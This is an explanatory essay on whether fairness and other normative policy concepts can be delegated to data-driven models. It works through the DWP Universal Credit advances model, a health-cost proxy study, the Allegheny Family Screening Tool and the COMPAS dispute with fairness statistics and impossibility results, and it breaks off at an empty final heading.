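# Whether fairness and other normative policy concepts can be delegated to data-driven models

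## What a policy judgement contains, and what it means to delegate it

Governments use data-driven models, which are programs fitted to data, to help decide whom to investigate, house, treat or detain. The models range from simple risk scores to large language models. Each use relies on at least one normative concept, such as fairness, justice, equity or need, which people use to say what ought to be done or what a government owes someone. Delegation means letting a model settle a question that an official, a legislature or the public would otherwise settle. Even a routine policy judgement has several parts, and whether a government can delegate a normative concept depends on which part the model takes over.

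### The judgements inside one decision

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays a benefit called Universal Credit. New claimants who need money before their first payment can request an advance. Some requests are fraudulent, so DWP must choose which ones its staff should check before paying. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's assessment of its own system's fairness, reports 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, with fraud and error of between zero and £60 million. A model scores the requests for risk, and an employee reviews the available information on those rated high-risk and approves or declines the advance.

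DWP ruled out both doing nothing about fraud and demanding evidence from every applicant, which would slow down all the honest ones. It once came close to the second option, when every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance, according to its published technical record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Any aim between these extremes reflects a view of how much trouble honest people should bear to protect public money.

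The department must also decide what to measure, because it cannot observe fraud directly. Its assessment counts a flag as correct when an employee then refuses the advance. If the employee refuses an honest applicant by mistake, the assessment still counts the flag as correct.

DWP also compares groups by the share of their requests that the model flags and the share of those flags that staff confirm. It divides each figure by the figure for the largest group and treats a result below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff were equally likely to refuse the flagged requests of both. DWP had enough data to test only one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, which was age. Other authorities, including Amsterdam in its own welfare model, have compared groups differently.

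Acting on these results means trading one harm against another. The model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection, and honest applicants whom it flags wait a median of one extra day. However, it raised more flags for some age groups, and a smaller share of those flags proved correct. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep it running, which it called "reasonable and proportionate". A critic could accept every figure in the assessment and still argue that DWP should have switched the model off until it was retrained.

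The last step is applying the rule to an individual applicant. The employee who handles a flagged request sees no risk rating and does not know that the model flagged it, which leaves some room for independent judgement. A rejected applicant can appeal or make another request.

Several people and institutions settled these matters. The governing party promised in its manifesto to reduce waste, the Cabinet Office recommended the method for comparing groups, the department chose the comparison group and the cut-offs, and an employee decides each flagged case. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that whether a system should have power over people at all (its legitimacy) is a question that comes before how it should use that power (its fairness). Anyone who discusses only a system's fairness has tacitly accepted that it should have that power.

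The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, and says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In an October 2026 written answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP said it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. With both models, the department delegates the choice of whose claim its staff will look at. That choice determines who faces delays and questions, though it is a smaller decision than one about money.

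### Three kinds of delegation

People can specify a standard and have a model apply it. A department might tell its analysts to use a model to flag every request with more than a 5% chance of fraud, provided that the model flags young and old applicants at similar rates. The model estimates the probabilities, but people have already chosen the definition of fraud, the 5% threshold and the rule about age.

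Developers can instead have a model learn the standard from thousands of past decisions by caseworkers, or from votes by members of the public, without anyone writing down what makes an applicant deserving. The model then reproduces the pattern in new cases.

An official can also ask a model what the concept requires. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, will answer a question such as whether it is fair to check younger applicants more often, even though the official has not said what "fair" means.

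Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, draw a related distinction between three forms of automation. Programmers may translate written rules into software, use machine learning to copy the informal judgement of people such as essay graders, or derive new rules by predicting an outcome that matters to policy. This classifies automation by where the decision rule comes from. If it is classified by where the standard of value comes from, a model that predicts fraud belongs with the written rules, because people chose the outcome and the cut-off even though the model found the predictive pattern.

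Whether delegation is acceptable may depend on the case. A computed standard can fail because the people who specified it left out something they cared about. A learned standard may fail because of the past decisions it was learned from. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) lists past bias among the ways policy learned from data goes wrong, along with the loss of nuance when a few recorded factors stand in for everything a decision-maker considered. When an official asks a language model, it is unclear why the model's answer should count for more than anyone else's.

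Real systems can mix these kinds. The Advances model computes a probability of fraud, which looks like a specified standard, but its developers trained it on the outcomes of past requests. To the extent that those outcomes reflect what employees found suspicious, the model has also learned the employees' unwritten standard.

### Score, target, threshold and base rate

DWP withholds most technical details of its model, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose 1,000 people request an advance and 50 of the requests are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the predicted outcome, is 5%. The target is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict, here a past finding of fraud. For each new request, the model produces a score, an estimate of the chance that the request is fraudulent. The threshold is the score above which the department treats a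 case differently, in this example by sending it to an employee.

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a person with recorded characteristics *v* receives a score *ψ(v)*, which estimates P(Y = 1 | V = v), the probability of the outcome given those characteristics. The decision rule flags the person if *ψ(v)* ≥ *c*, where *c* is the threshold.

With the threshold at 0.05, suppose that the model flags 200 requests and 30 of them are fraudulent. A confusion matrix sets the flags against the truth:

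| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Fraud makes up 15% of the flagged requests, three times the base rate, so this imaginary model improves on random selection about as much as DWP's does. It also flags 170 honest people, who make up 18% of all honest applicants (the false positive rate), 85% of everyone flagged (the false discovery rate) and 17% of all applicants (the false positive share). Each of these percentages can serve as a fairness measure, a statistic that analysts compare between groups to judge whether a model treats them fairly.

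If the threshold is raised to 0.20, the model might flag 80 requests, of which 20 are fraudulent and 60 honest. The change would spare 110 honest people a check and let 10 more frauds through, or 11 people spared for each extra fraud missed. The data determine this ratio, but not whether to accept it.

A real department never sees the whole table. Its "fraudulent" column records what staff concluded, and the department learns little about unflagged requests unless it checks some of them. DWP does this by sending staff a random control group along with the high-risk cases.

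### Procedural and substantive fairness

Procedural fairness concerns how officials reach a decision, while substantive fairness concerns the decision itself, including its effects on people and whether it serves the right goal. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter that uses the automation of welfare benefits as an example, connects procedural fairness with the absence of arbitrariness, meaning that officials apply rules predictably, do not set them aside for friends, and can give reasons for the distinctions they draw. Software can easily apply rules the same way to everyone, but it could still place most of the burden on people who are already badly off.

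Applying a rule consistently does not guarantee that the rule is sensible. Barocas and colleagues imagine a coach who always picks the track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach applies the same rule to every runner, but shoe colour has nothing to do with winning races.

*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who divided justice into a constant part, "Treat like cases alike", and a varying criterion for when cases are alike. A procedure can enforce the constant part, but the criterion has to come from a moral or political view. Suppose two applicants have the same fraud score, but one has savings and the other has no food in the house. They are alike in risk, but a day's delay would harm the second applicant more. A department that treats them identically has chosen risk as its criterion for when cases are alike.

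The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the complaint that someone fared worse than others from the complaint that she fared worse than she should have, regardless of how others fared. An honest applicant whom staff wrongly refuse can make the second complaint even if error rates are identical across groups.

### One concept, rival conceptions

A concept is contested when people who all understand it dispute how to apply it correctly. The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the classic account in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), which set out conditions for such disputes. The concept must refer to a valued achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders. What counts as achieving it must be able to change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept, and must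 have some grasp of their criteria.

Gallie's example is an imaginary bowling championship with no points or judges, in which the champions are whoever plays the game best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters call their own side the true champions. The supporters understand each other and have evidence for their claims, but no general principle can rank the teams. Gallie answered the objection that the teams are playing different games under one name. He argued that they share a single dispute if they all derive their style from an exemplar whose authority they all accept, and if their competition plausibly helps to sustain that exemplar's achievement.

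He counted social justice among his real examples and found two main versions of it. In the first, justice means giving people what they merit. In the second, it means that people cooperate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and share what they produce so that everyone who cooperates can have one. The two versions can lead a welfare office to different decisions, since the office would focus on what an applicant has earned under the first and on what the applicant lacks under the second.

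In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) described the same situation by distinguishing the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People who disagree about justice can still agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons when assigning basic rights and duties, and that their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can agree on this because each is free to interpret "arbitrary" and "proper" differently, and a conception of justice is a particular interpretation. Rawls conceded that the distinction "settles no important questions".

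Gallie and Rawls disagree about what argument can achieve. Gallie thought that respectable arguments sustain disputes over concepts such as justice but cannot resolve them. Rawls defended one conception of justice, based on the principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, though he did not expect to convince everyone. If Rawls is right, a model's answer about justice could be closer to or further from the best-supported conception, whereas on Gallie's view there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

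### Why facts alone do not say what to do

Suppose a good model could establish that 8% of requests with a certain profile are fraudulent. Concluding that staff should check these requests requires a further premise, such as that a check is justified whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 5%, and this premise expresses a value. More data might correct the 8% to 7.6%, but it would not show that 5% is the right threshold. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about the goals behind a model, which often conflict in ways that more data will not resolve.

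The same kind of fact can support opposite policies. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that air passengers differ in how likely they are to carry a forbidden item, yet people consider it fair to screen everyone's bags and may consider it unfair to screen high-risk passengers more. DWP's model also starts from differences in risk, but uses them to select people.

Some factual statements seem to settle what officials should do because their wording includes an earlier value judgement. If an applicant is entitled to an advance, the department should pay it, but only because a legislature has already decided who is entitled. Measurements can also hide value judgements. Participants in the accountable software workshop observed that decisions about what to measure often contain normative judgements, which the algorithm then makes look objective.

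A model trained on past decisions could show that officials drew the line at 5%, but that is another fact and does not supply the missing premise. Someone would still have to judge that the officials' practice should continue. A survey of the public or a language model's answer that 5% is fair leaves the same gap. Each may be a good reason for choosing 5% if there is an argument for trusting past officials, the public or the model on such a question.

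### Who disagrees

Some people want governments to write down their values and optimise for them. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, give a reason to do so: formalising a problem can make a vague policy judgement concrete enough to debate, although careless formalising can change the problem itself. Others want officials and elected bodies to set the values and leave the rest to models. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, expects AI to improve routine benefit decisions but argues that value-laden trade-offs need a democratic legitimacy no technical system can provide. A third group denies that anyone can specify fairness for a model to optimise. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear connection to what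 happens to people. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that decisions requiring contextual moral judgement should not be delegated to algorithms, however capable they become.

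## Turning a policy aim into something a model can predict

A legislature can tell a housing office to help those in need, but an analyst cannot train a model on that instruction. The model has to be trained to predict a recorded outcome, such as a hospital bill, an eviction or a court order, and no administrative database records need itself. Someone has to choose which outcome will stand in for need, and that choice strongly influences who gets help.

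### Constructs and proxies

Social scientists call an abstract quantity such as need, poverty or teaching ability a construct. Researchers cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this approach to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*. In the simplest case, an analyst takes one observable thing, called a proxy, and treats it as if it were the construct.

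Even a simple proxy, such as using recorded income to measure socioeconomic status, requires two assumptions. The analyst assumes that status depends only on income and that the records show a person's true income. The first assumption fails for an artist with a fortune but low earnings. The second did not hold for Universal Credit, according to a Human Rights Watch investigation that Jacobs and Wallach cite. The system added up the wages a claimant received during a one-month period, so someone who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and would get too little benefit.

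More data reduces random error but not systematic error. If each measurement equals the true value plus a random error that averages zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true value. But if the records consistently understate one group's need, a larger dataset gives a more precise estimate that is still too low.

Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking first whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. One New York teacher's effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. They then list seven tests of validity:

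| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct by accident? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the analyst left out of it? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? |
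| Consequential | What happens to people when institutions use it? |

A measure of a contested concept such as need has trouble passing the content test, because it cannot cover the whole of need if people disagree about what need is. In some research traditions, a measure counts as valid only if the concept has a single agreed meaning. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that analysts say which meaning they are measuring. A health service could therefore define need as the number of chronic illnesses a patient has and test its measure against that definition, but the tests would not show that the service should care about that number.

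### Health cost as a measure of health need

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Because places are expensive, hospitals and insurers use commercial models to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the inputs, scores and target of one widely used model for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

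The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model's target was each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. The developers had left race out of the inputs. The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

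The researchers tested a form of calibration. With *R* for the score and *Y* for an outcome, they asked whether E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White], which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. The equation roughly held when *Y* was cost but failed when *Y* was illness. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A developer who checked the model only against cost, its own target, would have found little wrong.

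The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that poor patients struggle to get care even when insured, and that mistrust and doctors' prejudices also reduce the treatment Black patients receive.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

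They then trained three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. Avoidable cost means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
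| Chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both costly and sick patients, and a developer could have defended any of the targets. Yet the choice of target almost doubled the Black share of the group.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the same places at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

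The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Need, risk and expected benefit

Changing the target to illness did not remove the health systems' assumption, noted by Obermeyer and colleagues, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Need is how badly off someone is, risk is the chance that something bad will happen to them, and expected benefit is how much the programme would reduce that chance. The patient with the greatest need may not be the one at highest risk or the one the programme would help most.

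Suppose a housing office has one place on a support scheme and three households apply. Household A is a family with a disabled child in a damp, overcrowded flat, but its tenancy is fairly secure. Household B is a man who has lost several homes, and the scheme probably wouldn't help him. Household C is a worker who has just lost her job and fallen behind on the rent, and a few months of support would probably be enough.

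| Household | Severity of present need (0–10) | Chance of losing home without help | Chance with help | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| B | 6 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| C | 3 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

Household A comes first by need, B by risk and C by expected benefit. If nobody gets the place, the expected number of households that lose their homes is 0.30 + 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.40. Helping A lowers it to 1.35, helping B to 1.30 and helping C to 1.10. An office that wants to prevent as much homelessness as possible should choose C, while one that puts the worst-off first should choose A. A perfectly accurate risk model would rank B first. Someone could defend choosing B by arguing that those in most danger have a claim to help even when it will probably fail, but this is a third moral view, and the model's accuracy is not evidence for it.

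Benefit is also the hardest of the three to learn from records. It is the difference between two probabilities, P(loses home | no help) − P(loses home | help), but each household either gets help or does not, so no record shows both outcomes. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a similar problem in policing, where accurate predictions of crime might simply lead police to make more arrests, and finding out whether police presence deters crime requires experiments.

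Many public bodies predict risk as a substitute for need. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to prioritise people for housing services. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), the model predicts three events in the year after an assessment: a jail stay, a psychiatric hospital stay, and four or more emergency room visits. The two medical outcomes count only if Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pays for them. Someone who sleeps rough but stays away from police and hospitals could get a low score. Risk is also a common target in child welfare. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) found that 56% of the papers it reviewed on American child welfare algorithms tried to predict it. One exception, CANS, uses a child's level of need to recommend one of six levels of care, from independent living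 to residential treatment.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County also uses a model when someone reports a child who may be at risk. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse or severe neglect, but call screeners have discretion over other reports, such as those about truancy or a parent's drug use. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given these reports a score from 1 to 20. The county's human services department explains in a research review (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) that the default is to investigate if the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16. If the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default.

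The tool predicts whether a court will order the child removed from home within two years of the report. Its first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again after screeners had dismissed the first report. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives the developers' reasons for dropping that second target. Repeated calls could come from a custody dispute, and screeners found many of the high-scoring calls unconvincing. Black children were also more over-represented in initial reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicted reports tended to over-represent them too.

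Removal is closer to serious harm, but it is also a decision by officials. A model trained on removals may learn which families the authorities act against rather than which children are in danger. The developers acknowledge that true rates of maltreatment are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine". The training data was also incomplete because it included only the reports that screeners had chosen to investigate, about 46,000 of 82,000.

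To check the scores, the developers compared them with records from the hospital that most local children use. Children in the high-risk group had 1.73 times the odds of a later visit for an injury. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89). The developers also looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause, and found no strong link overall. But among children who were not Black, the high-risk group had 1.68 times the odds of a visit for cancer, slightly more than the 1.60 for abusive injuries. For those children, the score may partly reflect poor health or frequent contact with hospitals.

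The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) audited the tool from outside. *The Devil is in the Details*, from the ACLU, examines how technical design choices can work as policy decisions. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, summarises the findings as risk by association, excessive data collection and the lack of any way to amend past data. The tool gives every report the highest score of any child on it, and its inputs include jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records. The auditors object that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families, who can do nothing to remove it (HRDAG, 2023).

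Studies of the tool's effects on racial gaps are more favourable. According to the county's research review, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk reports. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which summarises a Stanford evaluation that the county commissioned, cites suggestive evidence that the gap in removals disappeared. The evaluators' full report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2024), makes the more cautious claim that, for outcomes over six months, the changes "generally narrowed but did not eliminate" racial differences.

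*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023) cites a study that found racial bias in the tool's recommendations, which workers reduced by overriding them. This finding and the favourable results can both be true, because staff who use a biased tool selectively may still treat families more equally than staff without one. None of these comparisons shows that removal is the right outcome to predict. The same paper cites research that found a mismatch between screeners' aims and the tool's target.

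In October 2026 Allegheny County's website still described the tool as in use. The DHS page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", while another DHS page says it predicts "future involvement in child welfare". Harm, involvement and removal are different outcomes. A child can suffer harm that no official discovers, and an agency can be involved with a family for years without removing a child.

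### Targets of convenience

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Passi and Barocas, uses six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team to study how analysts choose targets. The team's definition of its problem stayed open to negotiation throughout, and people rarely considered ethics explicitly when they settled it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, which Barocas co-wrote, says that decision-makers usually adopt a "target of convenience", an outcome for which they already have data. Police forces use arrests as a stand-in for crime because nobody can observe every crime, and COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, relies on the same substitution. Medical costs were convenient because insurers already recorded them. They were also the industry's normal choice, and a professional review had judged the accuracy of ten leading health models by how well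 they predicted costs.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan draw a stronger conclusion about predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to predict an outcome for each individual and then make decisions based on the predictions. They argue that the same flaws undermine developers' own claims of accuracy, efficiency and fairness in one application after another. For example, the target may be poorly chosen, or a good prediction may not show which intervention would work. Because redesigning a system does not easily remove these flaws, they want developers to have to show that it is not harmful.

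*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that officials who write rules by hand can debate each criterion and balance need against desert or other principles, but that this discussion is lost with predictive optimisation. Officials then have to fit all of these considerations into the target, and the data determine how much each criterion counts. A university that ranked applicants by predicted grades would favour those who take easy courses and overlook what applicants might add to campus life. It could combine several outcomes into one target, but would then have to justify the weights.

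### Whether a bad target can be corrected

Defenders of models can reply that an explicit target is easier to criticise than an official's unstated reasons. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the fault in the health model because its target was on record, and could measure the effect of changing it. Allegheny's developers dropped repeat reports as a target and published their reasons. By contrast, *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a study by Johnson and Zhang of rules that American housing authorities wrote by hand. The authorities placed veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens and rarely explained why, so it was difficult to tell whether they had intended this ranking.

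This is a good reason to prefer written targets, but it does not show that a particular target is right. According to Allegheny's research review, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones before the tool was introduced. If "risk" here means the model's own score, those decisions were mistakes only if removal is the right thing to predict. Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) endorses a claim with the same problem, that it would be ethically troubling to pass over whichever measure predicts risk best. In the health experiments, the model that best predicted total cost selected the fewest Black patients.

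Correcting a proxy also requires a view of the aim. Obermeyer and colleagues judged cost a poor target because they took the programme's aim to be meeting health needs, and the 84% improvement is an improvement by that standard. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the health system may have wanted to cut costs, in which case the target suited its aim and the objection should be to the aim. The replacement, a simple count of chronic illnesses, is also open to dispute because it gives high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure and does not measure who would gain most from extra care.

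The manufacturer of the health model accepted that equally sick patients should have equal scores, so the researchers could treat the gap as a fault and work with the company to reduce it. The disagreement in Allegheny is more basic. In discussion groups described in the county's research review, parents, lawyers and social workers said that such tools reinforce the punitive role of child welfare agencies and that the money would do more good if families received it directly. Predicting removal more accurately would not address these objections.

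## Statistical definitions of fairness, and what their conflict shows

Even when everyone agrees on what a model should predict, its mistakes can fall more heavily on one group than on another. Analysts check for this by comparing a fairness measure between groups, but the same model can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) lists eleven such measures. Researchers have proved that a model can rarely satisfy all the popular ones at once, so a government has to choose between them or find a reason to think that some have little to do with fairness.

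### Five measures and the complaints behind them

A confusion matrix counts the flagged true cases (TP), flagged innocent people (FP), unflagged true cases (FN) and unflagged innocent people (TN) among the N members of a group. Most fairness measures are fractions calculated from these counts, and a model satisfies a measure if the fraction is the same in every group.

| Measure | Figure that must be equal | Complaint it answers |
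|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | (TP + FP) / N | The model flags my group more often |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | The model flags more of the innocent people in my group |
| Equal false negative rates | FN / (FN + TP) | The model misses more of the true cases in the other group |
| Equal false discovery rates | FP / (FP + TP) | Flags in my group are more often wrong |
| Calibration | Share of true cases among people with a given score | The same score exaggerates the risk in my group |

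Calibration, the test that Obermeyer and colleagues applied to the health model, uses scores instead of flags. It requires that P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) for every score s, where Y = 1 means a true case, S is the score and G is the group. A stricter version, which Hedden uses, also requires this probability to equal s, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are true cases.

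Equal false positive and false negative rates express the idea that a model should treat people alike if they behave alike. Equal false discovery rates and calibration express the idea that a flag or a score should be equally good evidence about anyone. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* points out that the maxim "treat like cases alike" supports both ideas, because people can be alike in what they do or in how they score.

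Statistical parity ignores behaviour, and Hedden objects that even a model with perfect foresight would violate it whenever base rates differ. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives the example that if men reoffend more often than women, enforcing parity could keep women in prison longer even though they are less likely to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds statistical parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending but better suited to jobs and university places, where the law may require equal shares.

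Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares people instead of groups. A model must treat two people similarly if they are similar for the purpose at hand. In symbols, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d is the difference between two people x and y, and D is the difference between the results that the model M gives them. The formula has no content until someone defines d, which means deciding when two cases are alike, as with Hart's maxim.

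Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. As Binns explains it, a woman should get the same result that she would have got if she had been born a man. Suppose an employer's model favours mathematics graduates, and schools and families steer girls away from mathematics. A woman who applies might have had a mathematics degree and a higher score if she had been born a man. The model's fairness then depends on whether the path from sex through education to the job is unjust. Analysts can draw that path in a causal diagram, but they need a moral view to judge whether it is unjust.

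### A worked example

Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, a model flags 60% of the true cases, and 60% of the people it flags are true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Innocent people flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Innocent people not flagged | 300 | 720 |
| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% |
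| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The model's flags are correct equally often in both groups, and it misses the same share of true cases in each, but it flags innocent people in group A at four times the rate in group B.

Chouldechova gives an identity that explains this result. Let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the share of flagged people who are true cases (one minus the false discovery rate). Then:

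FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The derivation starts with the true cases that the model catches, which number N × p × (1 − FNR). For each of them, the model wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV innocent people. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) innocent people in the group gives the false positive rate. For group A this is (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 40%, and for group B it is (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 10%. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the model never flags an innocent person, in which case both rates are zero.

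Analysts could try to lower group A's false positive rate to 10%. If they kept the false discovery rate at 40%, the model could catch only 75 of group A's 500 true cases. Catching 300 at that false positive rate would require a better model, one whose flags in group A were right 86% of the time. Analysts could also equalise the false positive rates by flagging another 240 innocent people in group B, but that would help nobody in group A and make 73% of the flags in group B wrong.

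### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: the strict version of calibration in each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for innocent people in both groups. A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

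This follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose that in both groups, true cases have an average score of x and innocent people have an average score of y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. This rearranges to y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x). If p differs between the groups while x and y do not, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means the model never makes a mistake.

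Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions, but sometimes only by making the scores less informative. An analyst can always meet them by giving everyone the base rate as their score, though this does not distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so a department cannot avoid the conflict by replacing the model with caseworkers who estimate the risks.

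### The COMPAS dispute

The theorem grew out of an argument about COMPAS, whose scores inform American decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, matched two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, with criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk.

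| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. Flores and colleagues added that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

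Both sides' calculations were broadly correct. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and that its error rates differed, including at the stricter cut-off of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

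Putting ProPublica's counts into Chouldechova's identity shows why the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones. The odds of reoffending, p / (1 − p), were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white ones, which multiplied the gap by 1.38. Scores were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which multiplied it by 0.85. The product of these three factors is 1.91, the ratio of the two false positive rates. The difference in base rates therefore accounted for much of the gap but not all of it.

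### What follows from the conflict

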